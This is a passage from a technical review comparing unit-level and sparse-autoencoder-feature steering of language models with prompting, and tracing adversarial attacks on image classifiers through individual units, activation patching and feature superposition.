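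Their labels predicted steering effects surprisingly well even without the filter for effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that. For each of several tasks, the researchers took the ten features with the largest coefficients in a discovery score, pushed each feature slightly up and down, and measured the change. The typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. In four sets of results, the coefficient had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the task-feature pairs, and 50% is no better than chance. Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards broad topics with much larger changes, which may be easier to predict.

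Changing individual units can match other control methods on AxBench. Ernst and colleagues searched for sets of units for 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 72 texts that contained the concept and 72 that didn't for each concept. Changing 64 units in the attention heads worked about as well as the benchmark's direction-based baselines. Matching more recent methods took about 1,000 units, which is less than half the size of the residual stream in the smaller model and less than a third in the larger one. The search takes more computation than estimating a direction once.

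### What steering costs in accuracy

AxBench checks whether a reply follows its instruction, but not whether its facts are right. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviour and correctness for Goodfire's Auto Steer. A user describes the behaviour they want in a sentence. Auto Steer then generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and sets each feature's activation.

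The researchers tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading, on 171 exam questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered every question for every behaviour under four conditions, producing 9,576 replies per model. A language model rated the behaviour and coherence of each reply on five-point scales.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
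|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. The drop was largest for styles that exam answers don't normally have. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Part of this loss came from replies that didn't give an answer in the required form, which the researchers counted as wrong.

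Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but their prompt raised the average behaviour score by only 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. A method that changes a model so little should do it little harm. A better comparison would weaken the steering until its behaviour score matched the prompt's, then look at accuracy. The paper's result is good evidence against using Auto Steer unmodified, but weaker evidence for its broader claim that steering methods face a fundamental tradeoff.

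Some evidence suggests that gentler steering would have reduced accuracy less. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports tests of 29 features at various strengths. Between −5 and 5 on its scale, steering did not significantly affect accuracy on MMLU or on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. This range was mostly the same for all 29 features. Steering within it is only useful if it also changes the behaviour enough, which has to be measured for each behaviour.

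The type of prompt matters too. *Mind the Coherence Gap* also tested Auto Steer on Llama models of the same two sizes, using 30 requests for each of ten goals. Plain instructions produced strong behaviour scores without harming coherence, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still scored lower on the behaviour. Asking a model to be funny may work well in an ordinary reply but poorly in a worked answer to an exam question.

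Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* describes steering as an addition to prompting for cases where prompting falls short, rather than a replacement. The results in the table give mixed support for this. Combining Auto Steer with a prompt produced the strongest behaviour on the smaller model, but Auto Steer alone did better on the larger one. Both models answered fewer questions correctly with the combination than with the prompt alone.

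### Units and features on the same task

Few experiments directly compare units, sparse-autoencoder features and prompts. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared them as ways to control a model's output language in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*. They asked three models to translate English sentences into German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese, with 100 outputs per language. To test prompting, they named the target language in the prompt. To test steering, they told the model only to translate and tried to set the language by changing either its language units or one sparse-autoencoder feature.

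The table shows averages over the five languages. The number in brackets is the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Prompt | Language units | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% (31) | 5% (1) | 96% (9) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% (35) | 25% (5) | 91% (12) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% (31) | 45% (11) | 91% (15) |

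Features beat units for every model and language. The researchers picked the best of three candidate features per layer by their results on this same task, which gives features a small advantage, but not enough to explain gaps this large. A stronger objection is that they tested only one method, from 2024, for finding and changing language units, and other methods might do better.

The BLEU scores for features are low partly because steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly but then continued with meaningless text.

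Steering did beat prompting on a second task. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in another language. With a prompt alone, the model answered in the right language 36% of the time for German, 29% for Spanish and 20% for Chinese. Steering with a feature achieved 38%, 80% and 82%, and combining the two achieved 84%, 95% and 96%. The combination also gave the most answers that were correct overall. In Spanish, for example, 64% of its answers were correct, compared with 44% for steering and 18% for the prompt.

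This is the best evidence here for adding steering to prompts. However, Zwirner and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which isn't specially trained to follow instructions. Prompting would probably compare much better with steering in the chat version.

In image models, features also give access to more concepts than units do, though for a less impressive reason. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They gave it a vocabulary of 5,000 concepts, increased the activation of one unit or feature at every position in the image, and recorded how the probability of each concept changed.

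Their steerability score adds up the squares of these changes. A feature that sends all the probability to one concept scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n concepts scores n × (1/n)² = 1/n. A score of 0.10 corresponds to ten equally favoured concepts, and the researchers called anything above that steerable. In a late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) qualified. About 100 sent nearly all the probability to a single concept.

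Joseph and colleagues then compared a quarter of the layer's units with a quarter of its features. The units gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 concepts and the features to about 550. Yet similar shares of units and features were steerable, and the strongest units matched the strongest features. The features covered more concepts because they far outnumbered the units. A larger set helps someone who needs a control for a particular concept, but it doesn't mean that a typical feature works better than a typical unit.

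The score also doesn't detect when a feature promotes unrelated words. A feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores 0.5, the same as one that equally promotes two words for the same animal.

### Reasons to prefer units, and reasons not to

A model's individual units are available immediately, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained first. Zwirner and colleagues note that the project behind the Gemma autoencoders stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 20 million gigabytes. Anyone working with a model that has no published autoencoder would also need storage and computing power to train one, though on a smaller scale.

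An autoencoder's features may also fail to match what the model represents, even when the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations fairly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

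Practical tests have also been discouraging. In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that read one trained direction. The team decided to give fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines matched several promising autoencoder results, such as finding poor-quality data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that the gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

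These last tests measure detection, and a method that detects well can still be poor at controlling a model. They also aren't evidence for single units, because the best-performing method was a trained direction, which can use every unit in a layer.

The most impressive result for units comes from 12 short tasks on which Ernst and colleagues compared their 64 units with function vectors, which are directions made by averaging the outputs of attention heads that matter for such tasks. Even with the best layer chosen for each task, function vectors reached 63% in Llama and 43% in Qwen when the answer was in the prompt, and 57% and 33% when it wasn't. The 64 units reached at least 87% in all four cases.

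Some of that lead probably comes from the search rather than from using units, since a function vector is only an average. On AxBench, where some of the competing methods were also trained, the units only matched them. Comparing the units with a direction tuned with the same effort on the same 12 tasks would separate the two explanations.

Changing only a few units is appealing because a person can inspect them all, but it doesn't always work well. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether changing units could make models decline to answer ambiguous questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing three units made the model decline 52.0% of the time on one set of questions, and changing 100 units raised this only to 58.2%. In Gemma 7B, the researchers found a single such unit. Changing it made the model decline 11.6% of the time on another set, compared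 with 56.8% when they changed every unit in the layer.

The same kind of information can thus be concentrated in a few units of one model and spread over many in another. The main arguments against relying on units are this variation and the fact that changing a polysemantic unit also affects the unrelated concepts it represents. Zwirner and colleagues' language units varied between models too, working for 80% of German translations in Llama and 5% in the smaller Gemma model, while a feature worked for 97% in each. A developer can't assume that the next model will have units that control even something as basic as the language of a reply.

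### Whether any of this helps people

All these comparisons ask whether a method changes a model's output, not whether it helps anyone work with the model.

Language models rated the replies in AxBench and in the tests of Auto Steer, and their ratings can be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that were clearly about the right topic but received a concept rating of zero. They also ran a trial in which Danish undergraduates rated steered replies. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than the language model on some measures. There was no clear sign that either the students or the model favoured one steering method, but the trial was too small to rule this out. The students also only rated finished text and did not try steering a model themselves.

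People can already use interfaces to steer language models. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors look up the features of several open models, read their labels and turn the features up or down. Goodfire presents its features to engineers as a way to avoid endlessly rewording prompts. But the automatic ratings in AxBench don't measure whether engineers fix faults faster with these tools than with prompts.

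In AxBench's prompting baseline, a language model writes the prompts that ask for each concept. A person in a hurry may write worse ones, which would reduce prompting's lead. But the same person may also pick the wrong feature from a list of 131,000 with unreliable labels, which would make steering less effective.

Auto Steer avoids that problem by choosing the features itself. The user types a sentence, as with a prompt, and never has to look at a feature. This is convenient, but it gives up the benefit Bau and colleagues had in mind, which was letting people see what a model represents and adjust it directly.

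Researchers could study that benefit by giving engineers a model with a known fault, such as a chatbot that switches language mid-conversation. One group would have only prompts, a second would also have labelled units or features, and a third would have the same controls as the second but with the labels shuffled. The researchers would record how many engineers fixed the fault, how long they took, what else they broke and how confident they were. If the third group felt as much in control as the second, the labels would be making engineers more confident without improving their control.

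## Tracing an adversarial attack through the units

Painting and steering programs set activations directly, but an adversarial attack can change them only by changing the image's pixels. Researchers can find which units an attack affects by recording the units' activations before and after it.

### How to trace an attack

1. Pick an image that the network classifies correctly. Run it through the network and record the activations of every unit in one layer.
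2. Attack the image and check that the network now gives the wrong label.
3. Run the attacked image and record the same units again.
4. Rank the units by how much they changed.
5. Compare the ranking with two lists: the units whose ablation does most damage to recognising the true class, and the equivalent units for the target class.

The two lists in step 5 exist before the attack, so nobody can choose units afterwards to suit a story. Ranking units only by how much the attack changes them makes that easier to do. In one example, *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) ranks units by how differently they responded to a photograph of a boxing ring and its attacked version. Unit 470 responded strongly to the original, and the attack largely suppressed it. The paper concludes from this unit and one at the other end of the ranking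 that the attack seemed to hide the ropes and amplify something related to people. That may be right, but among hundreds of units, the most changed ones will often suggest some plausible story.

The results also depend on how change is measured. Bau and colleagues used the change in peak activation, the highest value anywhere in a unit's map. This ignores how large an area is active and gives more weight to units that output large numbers. A unit that falls from 50 to 45 changes by more than one that falls from 4 to 0, although only the second has stopped activating. Dividing each change by the unit's usual range would correct for this difference in scale.

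### From ski resort to bedroom

Bau and colleagues took a photograph that their scene classifier, VGG-16, correctly labelled as a ski resort. They used the Carlini and Wagner attack to alter the photograph so that the network labelled it as a bedroom. The altered photograph looked the same as the original.

They then examined eight units in the last filter layer: the four most important for ski resorts and the four most important for bedrooms, as measured by ablation. The peak activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell. The units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in parts of the picture that contained no such objects.

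One photograph might not be typical, so they repeated the measurement on 1,000 images, attacked towards various wrong classes. On average, peak activations changed most in the few units that mattered most to the true class or the target class.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports the same pattern for projected gradient descent. Successful attacks lowered the activations of units important to the true class, raised those of units important to the newly predicted class, and barely affected the rest. In failed attacks, the activations of all units fell, yet the label stayed the same. A drop in the snow unit is therefore not enough to identify a successful attack, because successful attacks lowered only some units and raised others.

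The activations of whole layers move in a similar way. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The activations of the attacked images had moved towards the centre of the cluster of clean images from the target class.

### Whether sensitive units are also interpretable

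In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether the units that attacks disturb most are also the ones that match concepts best. They used untargeted projected gradient descent to attack ResNet-152, an image classifier, on images in which people had marked concepts pixel by pixel.

For each unit k and image x, they made a mask M_k(x) that is 1 wherever the unit's activation is among its strongest 5% and 0 everywhere else. They defined the unit's sensitivity as:

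v(k) = average of ‖M_k(x) − M_k(x′)‖₂

Here x′ is the attacked version of x, and the average is over all pairs of images. The two masks differ by 1 at every position that the attack switched on or off, so the norm is the square root of the number of switched positions. If an attack switches 400 positions, the norm is 20.

Comparing masks instead of raw activations prevents layers with large activations from dominating. But the measure misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold, and the square root favours units that change slightly in many images. A unit that switches 4 positions in each of 100 images has a sensitivity of 2. A unit that switches 400 positions in one image and none in the other 99 has a sensitivity of 0.2, although both units switch 400 positions in total.

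To test the link, Xu and colleagues added up the interpretability scores of the N most sensitive units in a layer and compared this total with the totals for N units picked at random, for six values of N from 10 to 100. The p-value is the probability that a random set would score at least as high. It was below 0.05 in most cases, so the sensitive units tended to match concepts better than random ones.

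Xu and colleagues used an unusual interpretability score in this test. They averaged each unit's IoU over all concepts, whereas network dissection scores a unit by its best match. With ten concepts, a unit with an IoU of 20% for beds and zero for everything else averages 2%, while a unit with an IoU of 3% for all ten averages 3%. The second unit counts as more interpretable, though it would not get a label under the usual 4% cutoff. The result may therefore partly reflect units that weakly match many concepts.

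The link was stronger in the two deeper layers Xu and colleagues tested than in the two shallower ones. They attribute this to attacks causing only subtle changes in shallow layers. More of the sensitive units in the deep layers matched objects and parts, while those in the shallow layers mainly matched colours and textures.

Layer size could also explain this. The shallowest layer in the test has 256 units and the deepest has 2,048, so the 100 most sensitive units make up 39% of the first and 5% of the second. The top 39% of a layer can't differ from a random group of the same size as sharply as the top 5% can. Taking the same percentage of each layer would give a better comparison.

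They also followed two targeted attacks through the layers. In an attack that made the network classify a table lamp as a couch, a shallow unit for the colour orange responded less to the attacked image. In one that made it classify an airliner as a seashore, a unit for blue responded to both the original and the attacked image, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue. In the deepest layer, the lamp and airplane units responded less and the sofa and beach units responded more, much like the snow and bed units in VGG-16.

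### Suppressing, promoting and balanced perturbations

Xu and colleagues call this combination of falling and rising activations a promotion-suppression effect. They also sorted the parts of a perturbation this way, but measured class scores instead of unit activations.

They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels. For each square, they removed the perturbation from that square alone and recorded two numbers: how much the score of the true label rose (d₀), and how much the score of the target label fell (dₜ). They replaced negative or tiny values with a small positive number and calculated:

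r = log₂(dₜ / d₀)

A square mainly suppresses the true label if r is below −1, mainly promotes the target if r is above 1, and is balanced if r is in between. For example, if cleaning a square raises the true label's score by 2 and lowers the target's by 6, r is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, so the square mainly promotes the target. The cutoffs are a convention and correspond to a twofold difference between the two changes in score.

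When the attack changed the label from badger to computer, most squares were promoting. Squares tended to be balanced where the parts of the image that supported the two labels overlapped.

Two further experiments tested which parts of a perturbation an attack needs. In one example, Xu and colleagues allowed an attack to change only the region that most supported the true label, "flatworm". The largest distortion the attack needed in any square then rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Suppressing the true label was inefficient when the attack could not also change the places that could promote the target.

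In the other experiment, they confined attacks to the squares that most affected the scores. On one network, the Carlini and Wagner attack had originally changed about 268,000 pixel values per image. The confined version changed about 21,000 and still succeeded every time, though its L2 norm rose from 0.70 to 0.73, so more than nine-tenths of the altered pixel values had been unnecessary. Some of the unit changes in a trace may also be unnecessary, and ranking them by size can't identify which ones.

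### Whether the labels still apply to attacked images

A unit's label, such as "bed", comes from ordinary photographs. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such labels hold for attacked images and concluded that they don't. If a bed unit becomes active on an attacked image of a ski slope, that may not mean the network detects a bed there.

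They attacked each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs towards each of the ten classes that the networks ranked least likely, which gave 500,000 attacked images. They built each attack to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once. For every unit, they then collected the 1% of clean images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most.

Unit 147 in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in clean photographs. In attacked images, it responded to many kinds of objects, most of which the network now misclassified as birds. It did not respond to attacked images that actually showed birds.

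To check this across all filter layers, Dong and colleagues compared the classes of the clean images that activated each unit with the true classes and the target classes of the attacked images that activated it. The more a unit specialised in a few related classes, the less the true classes of its attacked images resembled the classes of its clean ones, and the more the target classes did. Units for colours and textures, which occur in many classes, were less affected.

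They also measured distances between images in the last filter layer. The first ratio in the table is the attacked image's average distance from clean images of its true class, divided by the usual distance between clean images of that class. The second is the attacked image's distance from clean images of the target class, divided by the usual distance between the two classes. Both ratios would average about 1 for images the attack had not affected.

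| Network | Distance from true class | After adversarial training | Distance from target class | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Dong and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the last filter layer's activations on an attacked image and on the original. After this training, units responded to similar things in clean and attacked images. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 45.7% on attacked images but fell from 68.2% to 62.8% on clean ones.

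The improvement is smaller than it looks, because those attacked images were made to fool the old networks. A new attack that changed each pixel's brightness by at most 5 steps out of 255 reduced the retrained VGG-16's accuracy to 10.2%. Images made to attack the retrained network can presumably still fool its units.

Dong and colleagues conclude that units don't truly detect objects and only respond to patches that help to tell classes apart, which goes further than their evidence. The airplane unit in VGG-16 was fairly accurate on ordinary photographs from a source it had never been trained on, and attacked images don't change that. A later short paper under the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), makes the milder claim that the features units learn are ambiguous.

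The measurements establish only that the bed unit is active and that later layers use its activity as evidence for a bedroom. Even the milder claim that "the network detects a bed" is therefore a problem when explaining attacks, because it suggests that something in the picture looks like a bed to the network in the way that real beds do. The label describes what the unit's activity usually indicates to the rest of the network, but it doesn't identify what in the altered pixels produced that activity.

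### Why unit changes may only describe an attack

As in the digit classifier, an attack on VGG-16 can't change the label without changing some units. The way the network computes its class scores partly predicts which units change.

Suppose that two units contribute to the bedroom score with weights of 3 and 1, and that an attack has to raise the score by 10. If both units are equally easy to change, the smallest change in L2 norm raises the first by 3 and the second by 1, since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. An efficient attack therefore changes the heavily weighted unit most. Ablation also tends to rank that unit as more important, because removing it lowers the bedroom score more. In VGG-16, the later layers complicate the calculation and some units are easier to change than others, but the tendency should remain.

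The network's design also partly determines whether each unit's activation rises or falls. The network turns negative results into zero, so a bed unit that outputs zero for an image of a ski slope can only rise. The snow unit is already active, so it can fall a long way.

The 1,000-image result is therefore close to what one would expect from any efficient attack on a network that relies on a few units per class. It would probably be similar even if none of those units detected a concept that people could name.

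*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports that, in the layer directly below the class scores, the units that attacks changed most also tended to contribute most to the wrong label. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a large change in a unit contributes a lot to the score unless the unit's weight is small.

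The link that Xu and colleagues found between sensitive and interpretable units may have the same cause. In VGG-16, units that were important to many classes matched concepts better. If attacks mostly change important units, the changed units will match concepts better than average, even if matching a concept doesn't make a unit vulnerable.

Attacks use many of the same units that real examples of the target class activate, and the attacked images move closer to those examples. This doesn't follow from arithmetic alone, because an attack could have produced the label "bedroom" through a pattern of activity that no photograph of a bedroom causes. The traces also show that the error is already present by the last filter layer, so the network isn't detecting snow and mountains correctly and then assigning the wrong label.

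### What a restoration test would involve

To find out whether an attack depends on a few units, researchers can use activation patching. They run the network on the attacked image but set those units to the activations they had on the clean image. If the right label returns, the changes in those units were needed for the attack to succeed in that setting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between patching clean activations into the altered run, to find out what restores the original behaviour, and patching altered activations into the clean run, to find out what breaks it.

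For the ski resort, one could restore the 20 most important units for each of the two classes and leave the other 472 as the attack left them. Counting how often the right label returns would not be enough. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the target label may lead by very little, and almost any helpful change could tip the balance back. A better measure is how much of the gap between the scores returns. Let m be the true label's score minus the target's:

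share recovered = (m restored − m attacked) / (m clean − m attacked)

Suppose "ski resort" leads by 8 on the clean image and trails by 0.1 on the attacked one. If restoring a single unit raises m to 0.1, the model gives the right label again, but this recovers only 0.2 / 8.1, or 2.5%, of the drop in m that the attack caused.

If the attack were spread evenly over the layer, restoring 40 of 512 units would recover about 8% of the gap. A recovery of 80% would be good evidence that it is concentrated. Three comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

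- **Random units.** Restoring 40 other units that are equally active on clean images should recover much less. Because the important units usually change most, it may be hard to find others that changed by the same amount. In the reverse test, researchers can get around this by shifting random units in the clean run by the same amounts.
- **Random perturbations.** Noise with the same norm as the attack should leave the important units mostly unchanged. If the snow unit falls just as far under harmless noise, its fall can't explain the wrong label.
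- **The whole layer.** Restoring all 512 units must bring back the clean label, because everything after that layer then receives its original input. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the program.

Patching can mislead because it may mix clean and attacked activations in a combination that the network never produces by itself. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for studying models that score text. It cites *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) as evidence that such combinations make some large patching effects spurious. The library measures how far patched activations are from their normal range and flags those that are both unusual and influential. A restoration test on attacked images could use the same check.

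The main text of the paper by Bau and colleagues does not report a restoration test or a comparison with random noise. The ski resort example therefore shows which units changed, but not how much of the attack depended on them.

### Experiments that intervene on attacked networks

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, argue that measures of sensitivity mostly reveal correlations. For the reverse test, they took clean images that a network classified correctly and replaced the maps of a few first-layer units with the maps from the attacked versions, leaving the rest of the first layer clean.

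In a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the maps of 3 of the 16 units reduced accuracy by 98%. Most other sets of three had little effect. The same units were critical under three kinds of attack, though the size of the effect varied.

This is strong evidence that a few units can be enough to carry an attack. Reporting the most damaging of the 560 possible sets of 3 units from 16 exaggerates what a typical set does, but chance alone could hardly produce a drop that large. However, the experiment doesn't support explanations in terms of snow and beds, because first-layer units respond to things like edges and colours. Coppola and Lee also found that the vulnerable units tended to have larger weights. Such units pass on any change in the pixels more strongly, which could explain their role regardless of what they represent.

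The closest match to a restoration test comes from speech recognition. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) tests a network whose units communicate in pulses. The researchers took 25,820 altered recordings that had changed the network's answer and restored the activations from the unaltered recordings at one of seven points in the network at a time. They counted how often the network returned to its original answer separately from how often it gave the correct one, because some of the original answers were wrong. They replaced the outputs of whole parts of the network rather than a few units, and they warn that a successful replacement doesn't show that any individual unit is uniquely necessary.

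Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, studied transformers that classify images by dividing them into patches. Their main attack alters an image until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from another class. They estimated each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then identified the units that were among the most important for the attacked image but not for the original. When they counted the top 2% of units as most important, few of these were new in the first three layers. In the late layers, 60% to 70% were new, though the share dropped sharply at the end of the network.

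They then multiplied the activations of the selected units by 0.1. In a 12-layer model, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 71.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.0% to 85.7%. Reducing activations in the first layer alone worked well, but reducing them only in the last few layers had almost no effect. Ranking by size of change would have favored the late layers. If the same holds for VGG-16, the snow and bed units show the attack's end result, and the changes that cause it occur in much earlier layers.

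Islam and colleagues don't report what happens when they damp the same number of random units, and there are two reasons to want that comparison. First, they apparently made the attacked images to fool the undamped network, and such images can stop working when anything in the network changes. In their own tests, a defence that adds random noise without identifying any units raised accuracy from 0% to 45.8% against the same attack. Second, damping the units they found on images from ten classes worked almost as well on a different set of 100 classes. That would be surprising if the attack depended on the units for its particular true and target classes, as it appeared to in the ski resort example.

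Large transformers also have a few activations that are far larger than all the rest and could dominate a trace. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that attacks seem to exploit them. In its experiments, adding extra learned inputs protected several models and narrowed the difference between these activations on clean and attacked images. The activations on attacked images returned to normal levels in one model but seemed to grow even larger in another, so protection can succeed without returning every conspicuous activation to its clean value.

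Learned features give a finer view than units, but the evidence from them is still preliminary. In an exploratory experiment on a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, Stevinson and colleagues attacked 10,000 images that the model had classified correctly. All of the attacks succeeded, whereas random noise left accuracy at 98%.

They then replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. At three of the four layers they tested, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% on attacked images and at 99% on clean ones. The reconstruction contains only what the autoencoder's features capture, so those features must carry enough of the attack to cause the errors. At the last of the four, accuracy rose to 11% on attacked images but fell to 86% on clean ones, so the reconstruction was less faithful there.

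Stevinson and colleagues compared which features were active in clean, noisy and attacked images, but did not restore individual features to see which ones mattered. Joseph and colleagues did intervene on features in CLIP. They suppressed 495 of 49,152 features to counter typographic attacks, in which someone fools the model by placing written words in the picture, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Because the words are visible, we already know what the model responds to in these attacks, but even a successful intervention against an imperceptible perturbation would leave that unknown.

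## Why a small change to the input can move so many units

An attack changes each pixel of a photograph too little for a person to notice, yet the snow unit's activation falls and the bed unit's rises. The layers between the pixels and those units must add up many tiny changes into a few large ones. One explanation is interference between features that share dimensions. An attacker can push many unrelated features slightly, and the errors accumulate in the feature the attack targets. A rival explanation is that attacks use real patterns in the images that predict the label but that people can't see.

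### How interference adds up

Suppose a layer represents M features. Feature i has an activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the layer's activations h are the sum of all the features:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Later layers read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. This gives:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

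The quantity vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two features. It is 0 if their directions are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. The terms after aⱼ are the interference that overlap adds to the reading, which would otherwise be exactly aⱼ.

On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the interference is small. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can also learn a negative bias that turns small false signals into zero. But a bias large enough for typical inputs may be too small for the worst-case inputs that an attacker looks for.

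Suppose an attacker can change the activation of every feature by up to 0.05. Raising the target feature alone increases its reading by 0.05. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising all of them adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is ten times as much. Features with negative overlap are just as useful, because the attacker can lower them.

The size of this gain depends on the norm. The limit in the example applies to each feature separately, as the L-infinity norm does for pixels. If 0.05 is instead the L2 norm of the whole change, an attacker who spreads it evenly over the 100 features can move each by only 0.005. Together they add 0.05, the same as pushing the target alone. Combining the two in the best proportion adds about 0.07.

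The largest change an attacker can make to a feature's reading under an L2 budget is the budget times the square root of the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all features, including its overlap of 1 with itself. If M features are spread evenly over d dimensions, that sum equals M/d, the number of features per dimension. With five features per dimension, an attacker could change a reading by √5 (about 2.2) times the budget.

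These calculations assume that the attacker can push every feature independently. A real attacker controls only pixels, and there may be no small change to the pixels that pushes a hundred features in the right proportions. On the other hand, Gorton and Lewis argue that in a network with many layers, false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again.

### The best attack on a compressed layer

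Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack for a network simple enough that they knew all its features. The input contains several numbers as evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and calculates a score for each class from them. Because the correct class can be found by addition, the researchers could check exactly whether an altered input still belonged to its original class, which nobody can do for photographs.

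Let wᵢ be the direction along which the network reads class i. In the trained networks, evidence for a class also entered the compressed layer along nearly the same direction. One unit of extra evidence for class i therefore moves h by about wᵢ, and it changes the target's lead over the source class by:

wᵢ · (w_target − w_source)

With an L2 budget, the best attack changes the evidence for each class, including those that are neither the source nor the target, in proportion to this number.

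This example has five classes in two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions overlap by −0.81. The table applies the formula to an attack from class 1 to its neighbour, class 2. The last two columns show a made-up input before and after an attack that multiplies the pushes by 0.08.

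| Class | Push | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 (target) | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −1.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the attack, so the correct answer hasn't changed. But its score falls from 0.62 to 0.49 while the score of class 2 rises from 0.37 to 0.51, so the network outputs "2".

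The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which have nothing to do with whether the correct answer is 1 or 2. Class 3 is next to class 2 on the circle, so raising the evidence for class 3 also raises the score of class 2. Class 5 is next to class 1, so lowering the evidence for class 5 also lowers the score of class 1. An attacker who could change only classes 1 and 2 would have to give class 2 at least 0.16 more evidence than class 1, and "2" would then be the correct answer.

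### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the attacks given by the formula with those found by projected gradient descent. Cosine similarity is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.

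This agreement mostly confirms the algebra, because projected gradient descent follows the gradient, and in a network this simple the gradient of the target's lead over the source is the formula itself. Square Attack is a better test because it uses the network's scores but no gradients. In the largest network, its changes had a similarity of 0.55 to the formula, which is lower than for projected gradient descent but still far from zero.

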